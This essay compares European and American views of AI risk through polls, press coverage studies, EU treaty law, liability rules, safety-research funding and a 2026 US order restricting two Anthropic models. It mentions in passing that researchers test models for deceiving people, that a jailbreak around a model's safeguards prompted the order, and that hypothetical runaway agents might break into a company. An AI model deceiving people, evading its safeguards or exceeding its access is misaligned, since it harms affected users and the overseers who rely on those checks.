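Legislators can judge a proposal without deciding whether its author is sincere. They can ask whether it covers products already on sale, who pays for it, who chooses the inspectors, and whether injured people can still sue. Amodei's September proposals do fairly well on the first question, because his evaluators would examine current models and how the company trains them. They do worse on the choice of inspectors, since each laboratory would initially invite its own, and he left liability to others. His request for help with antitrust law needs the most care. Letting rivals share details of dangerous incidents would pose little threat to competition, but letting them agree on how quickly to release new models could also keep prices high.

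## What the public and the press in each region worry about

Polls in both regions do not fit well with the idea that Europeans complain more than Americans about what AI is doing now, while Americans are more afraid of extinction. One would expect that pattern if the common picture of the two regions were right and politicians and executives described AI as they do simply because their voters and customers already see it that way.

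### Who thinks AI is already doing harm

*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven countries in continental Europe. Half of the Americans and 46 per cent of the Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 per cent of the continental Europeans.

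People were judging what AI has done so far, so if Europeans were more alarmed by present harms, Europe should have had the highest figure. The gap also appears among progressive voters. Up to 57 per cent of them in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, whereas positive and neutral answers dominated among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

Dessewffy, a Hungarian sociologist, suggests that Europeans have felt fewer of AI's harms. Europe does not lead the race to build the most advanced models, and the job losses attributed to AI have not begun there. About 63 per cent of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, while the European figures were between a third and a half as high. Americans who say that AI harms society may therefore be thinking of data centres or lost jobs rather than biased hiring programs, so the survey does not show that they care more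 about discrimination than Europeans do.

Many continental Europeans gave a neutral or "don't know" answer: 41 per cent in Germany, 43 per cent in Poland, 44 per cent in France, and 45 per cent in both Italy and Hungary. Dessewffy concludes that English-speaking publics have made up their minds about AI and continental ones have not. But he gives no comparable figure for Americans or Britons, and an earlier poll casts doubt on the contrast. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey of nine countries, in each of which between 33 and 40 per cent of people viewed AI neither positively nor negatively.

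Dessewffy does not quote the questions or say when people answered them. The article links to a Hungarian report dated 5 August 2026, so people answered before that September's warnings.

Other polls support his main finding. In YouGov's poll, between 31 and 36 per cent of people in the four English-speaking countries expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14 to 27 per cent in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In a 15-country poll reported that June by GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse. Ipsos (2026) found that 65 per cent of North Americans felt nervous about products that use AI, a larger share than in Europe.

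Opinion also varies within Europe. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, which asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, according to Futurism. Yet in YouGov's poll a few months later, Italians were among the most favourable. Those who thought AI had been good for job security outnumbered those who thought it had been bad by six percentage points in Italy, whereas in Britain those who thought it had been bad led by 56 points. The two Italian results are compatible, since people can be uneasy about where AI is heading and still think it has done little damage so far, but citing only one of the polls would badly misrepresent Italian opinion.

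How much people use AI does not explain the pattern either. Dessewffy found that 65 per cent of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, against 47 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of Britons, and he took the low American and British figures as a sign of scepticism. But Gallup found more fear in wealthy countries with many daily users, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). The Atlantic gap is also modest by global standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, groups North America and Europe together as more sceptical than South-East Asia.

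The EU's own Eurobarometer polls are of limited use here, since they question Europeans but not Americans.

### The same question about extinction

A few pollsters have asked Europeans and Americans identical questions about extinction. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, a British government body commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to interview about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries, between 9 and 13 October 2023. Using wording from the Center for AI Safety's statement, Deltapoll asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement ranged from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea, with the American, British, French and Italian figures in between, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*.

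No more than 13 per cent disagreed in any country, so at least 47 per cent of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed. More than half of respondents in nearly every country were worried about people losing control of AI. The largest group in Britain, France, Germany and the United States saw more risks than benefits, but the largest group in Italy saw more benefits.

In the most recent comparison, the British company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, asking them to judge the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* gives the French answers, and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* relays the American ones from the news agency TASS.

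| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 12.2% |
| Significant | 20% | 23.5% |
| Moderate | 26% | 26.6% |
| At least moderate (total) | 63% | 62.3% |
| None | 7% | 6.3% |

Americans were somewhat more likely than the French to pick the most extreme answer, but almost the same share in both countries saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. Britons and Canadians gave similar answers. Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the French or the Americans, though more than half still saw at least a moderate risk.

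In the same poll, support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51 per cent, and lowest in Germany, at 45 per cent, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). France and the United States were again nearly level, at about 48 per cent each.

### How much depends on the question

These are large numbers for a danger that came last when campaigners tested which messages would move people to act. The wording explains part of the difference. Politico's respondents had five answers besides "don't know", and three of them counted as at least a moderate risk, including the middle one, which attracts people who are unsure. Without the middle answer, the totals fall to 37 per cent in the United States and about 36 per cent in France. In the question about a pause, the option in favour also said that AI was already good enough, so people who wanted better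 AI but feared the risks had no suitable answer.

YouGov measures the fear differently. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asked 1,128 Americans which dangers on a list were most likely to cause human extinction and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first, with 55 per cent. When YouGov asked about extinction in all nine countries that month, only 9 to 16 per cent chose AI. Someone who thinks AI poses a moderate risk but considers nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more dangerous would count as worried in Politico's poll but not in YouGov's. On either measure, the differences between countries are small.

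Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which Americans estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent. Someone could therefore quote the survey accurately to suggest either that Americans think the risk is very small or that they think it is substantial.

The Politico poll's date also matters, because Public First carried it out within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and just after Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. British opinion has reacted to such news before. In 2016 only 5 per cent of Britons named AI among the most likely causes of extinction, and YouGov (2023) recorded a sudden ten-point rise in the year of ChatGPT's spread and the extinction statement. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry rising again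 in September 2026, after a week of warnings.

People may also fear extinction without it being their main worry. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. They worried much more about people using AI to hurt others.

### What newspapers reported

If news coverage shapes opinion, readers in each region might be learning different fears from their press. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, compared coverage in 27 countries. They began with 1.2 million online articles in English, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that contained at least one of 41 terms such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They kept only articles from national news outlets that a media-rating site had not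 classed as unreliable or satirical. After losing some of these to paywalls and dead links, they had 42,853 articles.

A language model, GPT-4o, then picked out the articles that described negative effects of AI and summarised each effect in a sentence. It found 47,731 effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these by hand, using the list of risks from the earlier comparison of company policies and 16 categories they added, including existential risk. GPT-4o sorted the rest. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each type of risk. One article could mention several.

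| Type of risk | Europe | North America | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 52.2% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 34.3% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 16.0% | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes and abusive language | 11.5% | 7.6% | 8.3% |
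| Existential, including loss of control | 9.0% | 6.7% | 7.2% |

European and Middle Eastern outlets emphasized existential threats more than outlets in any other region, contrary to the common view. But the difference from North America was small, at about one article in 11 compared with one in 15. Outlets in both regions wrote far more about jobs, deception and rights than about extinction.

Most of the European articles in this study came from Britain and Ireland, which supplied 6,166 of the 7,081 downloaded. Germany, France and Italy together supplied 496, or 7 per cent, and these were in English, so few people in those countries would have read them. Britain also hosted the Bletchley summit during these years, which probably increased its coverage of extreme risks. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about free British and Irish news sites, but very weak evidence about the French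 or German press.

Centre-left outlets published 62.5 per cent of the European articles, which could distort the overall picture of European newspaper coverage. However, this imbalance probably does not explain the high figure for existential risk. Centre-left outlets were also the largest group in the North American sample, and across all regions right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1 per cent of articles against 6.8 per cent).

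In the hand-checked sample, GPT-4o found 95 per cent of the existential risks, but a quarter of the effects it labelled existential belonged in other categories. The published instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, a definition apparently copied from another category. The model seems to have relied on the category's name, since it did well anyway. Allaham and colleagues left the concentration of power, one of the main concerns of the present-harm framing, out of the comparison because the model performed so badly on it.

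Counting mentions also misses how journalists treated a risk. An article that ridicules fears of extinction counts the same as one that endorses them.

### Whether politicians and companies follow the public

American federal policy has not followed public opinion closely. In early 2026, while Trump's officials were trying to override state AI laws, 65 per cent of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. By October 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and people had little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

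European governments have also departed from public opinion at times. The EU adopted the world's first broad AI law, but its populations now seem less convinced than Americans that AI is doing harm. In 2025, governments in several countries pushed for lighter rules, while a survey in six countries found citizens much less enthusiastic about deregulation (AlgoSoc, *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?*, 2025).

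Strict rules might make people less worried about AI. Across the countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States. Within the EU, Germans were among the most trusting and Italians among the least. Italians were also among the most concerned about AI. Trust and worry may be linked, but a few national averages cannot show whether trust reduces worry or whether calmer people are more likely to trust.

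A poll can show that a government is acting against majority opinion, but when policy and opinion agree, it does not show which came first. Sunak had met the heads of the AI laboratories and set up his taskforce before Deltapoll asked Britons about extinction. Wide support for regulation also does not show whether legislators should start with hiring software or frontier models, because respondents can favour regulating both without having to choose between them.

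Companies also disagree with the public. Mistral recommends continuing to develop the most advanced models, but only a third of French people in the Politico poll wanted that. Nearly half thought that laboratory employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, while a quarter, according to Clubic, saw a marketing ploy. Arthur Mensch's suspicion of such warnings is closer to the minority view.

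## Law and institutions as sources of the difference

Public opinion does little to explain why officials in Brussels and Washington describe AI differently, so the cause may lie in their laws and institutions. A good legal explanation has to show how a rule leads people to describe danger in a particular way, and to account for cases in which their descriptions changed under the same rule.

### The European Union's limited powers

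The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties. For the AI Act, legislators relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them harmonise national rules so that the single market works. In the recitals, they noted that some countries were already considering their own AI rules and that differing rules could fragment the market. The Act therefore lets AI systems move freely between member states and stops governments from adding restrictions it does not authorise.

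Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU regulate its internal market. An official who uses this power has to treat an AI system as something that companies sell across borders, which makes it natural to describe its dangers as product defects. Legislators also relied on Article 16, which concerns personal data, for the rules on police use of face recognition. Lawyers working from either article have little reason to mention human extinction.

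Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites this article to justify excluding military, defence and national-security uses from the Act. The Act does not apply to a face-recognition program that only an intelligence service uses, but it does apply if the police use the program too.

The treaty explains only part of the exclusion. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice limited such exceptions to activities that governments carry out without private companies. Governments nevertheless got an exception in the AI Act that also covers companies. They got a similar one in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, although the European Convention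 on Human Rights does not exclude national security. They evidently wanted more freedom than the law required. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) warns that the line between national security and policing is often blurred, which leaves room for abuse.

The EU's limited powers explain the wording of the AI Act better than its content. Legislators also used Article 114 to write the rules on systemic risk, which includes threats to public security. The Code of Practice now covers weapons and loss of control. California is not responsible for national defence either, yet SB 53 covers nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. A government without power over national security can evidently legislate about catastrophes if it treats them as a matter of public safety or dangerous products.

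### Precaution

According to the precautionary principle, officials should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against possible serious or irreversible harm. The EU treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and EU institutions have also applied it to food and chemicals. Nizza (2025) counts precaution among the traditions behind the AI Act and contrasts the Act with American executive orders, voluntary guidelines and rules for particular sectors.

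The precautionary principle is a poor explanation for why Europe would worry mainly about present harms. It is meant for uncertain, irreversible dangers such as human extinction, so it should shift attention toward those dangers. The harm to the Dutch parents is well documented, and officials don't need the principle to prevent it from happening again.

Policymakers outside the EU have also taken precautionary approaches. Sunak argued that leaders had to act on loss of control despite the uncertainty. ECIPE's *Empires of Exceptionalism* describes California's SB 1047 as a precautionary measure against extreme risks. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, attributes both Biden's executive order and the AI Act to precautionary principles but describes the Act as much more prescriptive.

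The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) applies the term "precautionary principle" broadly, to duties that make developers actively manage the risks of their products. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks derived from the principle do not suit large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead. If precaution means any duty to manage risk in advance, Europe and the United States both have precautionary laws. EU law does impose more such duties before a sale, but that difference is about when companies must act, not which dangers they must consider.

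### Rights and data protection

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the American model of technology regulation as market-driven, the Chinese model as state-driven and the European model as rights-driven. The European model has a clear legal source in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009. The Charter protects privacy, personal data and equal treatment, and the Court of Justice can strike down EU laws that violate it.

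Data-protection law has accustomed European lawyers to applying individual rights to computers. Since the 1990s, EU law has given people some protection against important decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. A lawyer trained in this tradition starts with a particular person and asks which of her rights a system affects. That encourages the present-harm framing, because nobody can bring a complaint about an extinction that has not happened.

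However, the Charter alone did not determine what the AI Act would contain. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the Act began as a product-safety law, and the European Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda against pressure from the Commission. This somewhat understates how much the first draft addressed rights, since it already covered hiring and public benefits, but Parliament still had to fight for more.

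*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) disputes that EU law is rights-driven. It argues that rights are tools for managing risk and balancing interests, and that the real aim of European regulation is stability. It also objects that calling the EU rights-driven implies that countries with different rules care less about rights.

The AI Act partly supports this criticism. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risks to an acceptable level, as an engineer does with the risk of electric shock. Someone who regarded discrimination strictly as a violation of rights would not accept any level of it. The Act's bans work more like rights, because a company cannot make social scoring lawful by reducing its risks.

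Biden's officials framed AI in terms of rights without a document like the Charter. They identified many of the same problems as their European counterparts but, unlike them, relied mainly on existing civil-rights laws and companies' voluntary cooperation. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on their *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, describes this choice in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* as consistent with traditional American restraint in regulating technology.

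### Lawsuits, agencies and free speech in the United States

Americans rely heavily on lawsuits after a harm has occurred. Lawyers often work for a share of any award, and each side can demand internal documents from the other before trial. Relying on lawsuits should encourage the present-harm framing too, because a lawsuit requires an injured person. For example, the parents who sued OpenAI over their son's suicide accuse it of failing to take reasonable care in designing and monitoring ChatGPT.

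A legislator who trusts the courts to handle ordinary injuries may conclude that only disasters need a new law. Lawsuits are a weaker remedy for disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

Specialised federal agencies may have a similar influence. The Food and Drug Administration checks AI in medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination at work. They can deal with a faulty scanner or a biased hiring program without calling it an AI safety problem. No single agency oversees general models, so people who talk about regulating "AI" may mostly mean those models. Britain fits this explanation well, since its ministers left most uses of AI to existing regulators and set up a new institute for frontier models.

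Several American states passed rules on hiring tools and chatbots even though courts and agencies could already deal with some of the harm. State legislatures have a general power to protect residents' health and safety and, unlike the EU, do not need to justify a law by its benefits for trade. Each can therefore regulate the dangers that worry its members most, unless Congress overrides it.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict or compel speech. In October 2024 a federal judge relied on it to block most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Such rulings give legislators a reason to prefer rules on weapons and hacking to rules on political deception. Consistent with this, the EU's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation among its four main risks, while California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

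But free-speech limits do not consistently favour the existential-risk framing. They threaten SB 53's disclosure requirements, but they did not stop Congress from acting against sexual deepfakes, and they have little bearing on whether an employer may reject job applicants because they are women. Courts have not yet settled how far free-speech law protects chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

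### Who pays when AI causes harm

If European law were consistently stronger on accountability, it should be easier to get compensation for harm from AI in Europe than in America. The European Parliament warned as early as 2017 that ordinary liability rules might be inadequate for robots that learn from their own experience and act in unforeseeable ways (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

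In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission shelved the proposal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it later that year. Micallef Grimaud calls the overall shift an inversion, from a focus on liability to rules that companies must follow before harm occurs.

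Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the European commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the national governments, saying there had been "a big reluctance" among them and no agreement was in sight. Mügge and Saari had likewise attributed the decision to a lack of support, and doubted that it was part of a coordinated plan to deregulate. The EU's institutions do explain the outcome in this case, because a proposal can fail if too many governments oppose it, even with the Commission's support.

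The European Parliament and Council's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not negligent. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Companies cannot avoid this liability by contract, and national governments cannot cap it.

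The directive compensates only people, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. Discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss alone is not enough for a claim, though other laws may provide compensation.

| Case | Compensation under the revised directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic program injures a patient | Yes, without proof of negligence |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's suicide | Possibly, if the chatbot was defective |
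| A hiring program rejects women | No, though equality law may help |
| A bank's AI agent loses a customer's money | No |
| A laboratory's agents break into another company | No |

The fourth case is realistic. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

The suicide case is harder. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that it only supplied words, while the family could reply that the software's design was defective. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky and his adviser Vogelezang predicted that the family would face "an impossible evidentiary burden". That seems too pessimistic for products put on the market after 9 December, because courts will be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence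 and, in some complex cases, presume a defect. But the directive does not apply to products already on the market by then.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might use this defence if a model behaved in a way nobody had anticipated.

The gaps in the directive affect both a woman rejected by a biased program and a company attacked by runaway agents. In September 2026 four prominent MEPs called for an AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. They were the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara and the German conservative Axel Voss. Benifei argued that fines under the AI Act punish a company without compensating its victims.

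During a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October, van Sparrentak said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". She wanted AI companies to answer for their models as other manufacturers do for their products, including during testing and development. She used the language of product safety even for AI agents that escape from a laboratory, as one would expect of a politician used to single-market law.

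Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the dispute as one between the centre-right and the left. But Voss, who also wants liability rules, belongs to the same political group as Kokalari. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen had made a similar argument to Kokalari's a week earlier, telling a conference in Dublin that the Act was sufficient for autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

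Some Americans also found their existing law inadequate. In October Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Politicians in both regions were therefore asking for similar remedies despite their different legal traditions. European law has stronger checks before a sale and will soon make it easier for injured people to claim compensation, but many other victims must still rely on national law.

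### Policy changed while the constitutions did not

The US Constitution and the EU's treaties cannot by themselves explain recent shifts in how policymakers approach AI risk, because neither changed during those shifts. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 and signed a safety accord with AI companies in September 2026 under the same Constitution. The EU's treaties also stayed the same between the adoption of the AI Act and von der Leyen's call for a slowdown. By autumn 2026, Virkkunen was discussing loss of control on Finnish television. The European Parliament and Council used Article 114 both to create the Act's high-risk duties and, in July 2026, to delay them.

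Framing can also influence law. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that shared visions of technology's future shape institutions and regulation, and that research on present harms informed the AI Act. They describe the Act as focused on those harms rather than speculative ones, a description that fits its list of high-risk uses much better than its duties on systemic risk. Their general argument is more convincing, because Parliament wanted more protection for rights, national governments wanted a wide security exception, and each used the negotiations to get its concerns into the law.

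Institutions better explain how long a framing lasts once officials have adopted it. An American president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, whereas a change to an EU law needs the support of the Commission, Parliament and enough national governments. The need for this support helped stop the liability directive, but it also protects the AI Act from sudden repeal. Opponents of the Act's rules on hiring software have so far won only a delay.

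## Industry, money and dependence as sources of the difference

Unlike the treaties and constitutions, the AI industry changed a great deal in these years. Other explanations of the regional difference therefore look at where companies build the most capable models, who funds research on the dangers, and which countries depend on foreign models. Britain and France are useful test cases because they are similar in size and each has part of the industry, yet their governments stress different risks.

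### Where the models are built

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, gave the speech *A new age of capital* (ECB, 2026) in Vienna on 14 September. According to ABC Color's *Lagarde urge a Europa invertir en IA para salvar su modelo social* (2026), she contrasted the 59 AI models developed in the United States and 35 in China with one each in France and Britain. She also said that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI and Europe 5 per cent.

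According to Știrile ProTV's *Șefa BCE avertizează*, the model counts cover 2025 and come from Stanford's AI Index. The index counts "notable" models, which can qualify through wide use or influence on other research, so not all 59 are frontier models. Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it is based in London but has an American owner. Britain has only one model in the count, so most of DeepMind's models were presumably counted as American. The figures may therefore be a better guide to who owns the models than to where the people who build them live.

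Location could affect how people frame AI's risks. Engineers at a frontier laboratory see new models months before customers do, and some of their colleagues have worried for years about loss of control. Most European officials encounter AI as a product that a hospital, an employer or a tax office has bought, so they ask what it does to patients, job applicants and taxpayers.

Comparing American states partly tests this idea within one country. California has most of the laboratories, but New York, which has far fewer of their staff, passed almost the same law on frontier models. Having the laboratories nearby may help such a law pass, but it does not seem to be necessary.

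People close to the models also worry about present harms. Timnit Gebru, for example, was working at Google when she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The industry's concentration in America can help explain why so many critics of both kinds are American, but not why a particular critic chose one framing over the other.

### Who pays for the research

The largest funder of research on extreme AI risks has been Open Philanthropy, a Californian grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made advanced AI a priority in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Its published grants include these:

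| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley | About $5.6 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | About £13 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | $55 million |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety, San Francisco | About $5.2 million |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service, Washington | Nearly $3 million |
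| 2023 | RAND, an American research organisation | More than $15 million |
| 2023 | Apollo Research, London | About $1.5 million |

These grants paid for very different work. Apollo tests whether models deceive people, which is directly about loss of control. The Washington centre, which received the largest grant, has written mostly about competition with China, computer chips and the supply of skilled workers.

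The grant to Horizon caused the most controversy. Horizon places technology specialists in government and congressional offices and pays many of their salaries. In October 2023 Politico reported that some Horizon fellows were working for senators and committees involved in writing AI rules. Critics feared that a billionaire's money was steering Congress to focus on distant dangers and to adopt licensing schemes that would suit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent of it, and Horizon denied pushing its fellows towards any particular policy.

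Outside fellowships are not unusual in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973. But a funder can influence an office without giving instructions, by paying for people who already think a certain danger is important, and Horizon's reply does not fully answer that concern. The critics would still need evidence that an office changed a bill because of its fellow, which a list of placements cannot provide.

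Politico made a similar charge against RAND that December, reporting that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order the same year RAND received the grants. RAND defended its independence. The order's reporting requirements for powerful models resemble what Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted, but its long passages on discrimination do not come from that agenda.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns in both Brussels and Washington, has had other donors. Elon Musk pledged $10 million to it in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million, though such tokens are hard to sell at their quoted price. Few campaign groups in Europe have a reserve this large.

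Groups concerned with present harms usually receive smaller grants. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, about a fifteenth of the Washington centre's grant. But the foundations behind this work are wealthy. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten of them had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. In October 2025 another group of ten, with many of the same members, promised $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. These pledges also cover education, work and the arts, so they are not directly comparable with Open Philanthropy's spending on extreme risks.

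American money has also supported digital-rights campaigners in Europe. European Digital Rights has received grants from the Ford Foundation and from the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros founded. In 2023 the Open Society Foundations announced that they would end much of their work in the EU, which left European campaigners looking for other donors. If European concern about extinction is attributed to American philanthropy, the same reasoning applies to European concern about rights.

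Some people have moved from research funded by philanthropists into government. Jade Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which received money from Open Philanthropy, and then worked at OpenAI. She later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in 2024. Governments may have hired them because few other people had studied frontier models closely. Even so, philanthropists helped decide which subjects this small group of specialists would know best.

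### Losing access to American models

In June 2026 Europeans found out how easily they could lose access to the most advanced American models. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company's statement that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some Europeans describe the order as Washington cutting off Europe, although it was broader than that.

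Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, and kept older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 available, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It did not try to sort customers by nationality. The case was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

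Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let people use the model to find weaknesses in software. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Yet two days earlier it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports.

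Europeans regained access to Fable 5 some weeks later. Mythos 5, which has weaker cybersecurity safeguards, remained limited to organisations that the American government had vetted, according to *EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026). Lagarde said on 1 October that the episode had not visibly disrupted the financial system. But she asked her audience to imagine a future in which nearly every bank relied on a few models to adjust its trading or find weaknesses in its own defences. Losing access could then threaten financial stability.

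American officials had restricted a model because they thought its abilities were dangerous. Lagarde saw the restriction itself as a danger, and her remedy was for Europe to have its own models. Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off* quotes her on the "awkward choice" Europe otherwise faces. It can adopt AI slowly to protect its data and lose the economic growth, or adopt it quickly and become dependent. She thought a supplier could then threaten to withdraw access during negotiations about tariffs or digital taxes.

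The order seemed to confirm *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published just a day earlier. In the scenario, Europe falls further behind in computing for years before an American ultimatum over the Dutch company ASML. In January 2025, when the story begins, American data centres have about 16 gigawatts more capacity for AI than European ones, and by the end the difference exceeds 200 gigawatts. *Europe 2031* did not have Europeans losing access to new frontier models until 2029, as Schaefer notes. The resemblance is loose, however, because a suspected flaw in one model triggered the real order, and most users got that model back within weeks.

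*Europe 2031* also describes a cultural gap. One of its main characters, a Commission official, returns from California convinced that her colleagues in Brussels do not grasp what is coming. Nicole Lemke of Interface, a European think tank, told Schaefer that Europeans are indeed quick to judge American ways of innovating. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute's European branch thought the portrait was unfair, because Commission staff understand the technology well even if they are not engineers.

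The scenario focuses on sovereignty, although a Semafor columnist who contributed to it says that his fellow writers consider human extinction possible and far worse than European decline. Its inspiration was *AI 2027*, an American scenario that warned of AI destroying humanity. But it discusses safety mostly in a list of questions and answers, which argues that Europe can make AI safer only by competing at the frontier.

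They propose fewer rules for building data centres, and they also propose partnerships with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which would own some of the centres. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute objected that copying the American approach would have consequences for safety. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought that spending public money on American partnerships would give Europe a false sense of security. He preferred to build on Europe's existing strengths, such as chip-making machines and specialised models.

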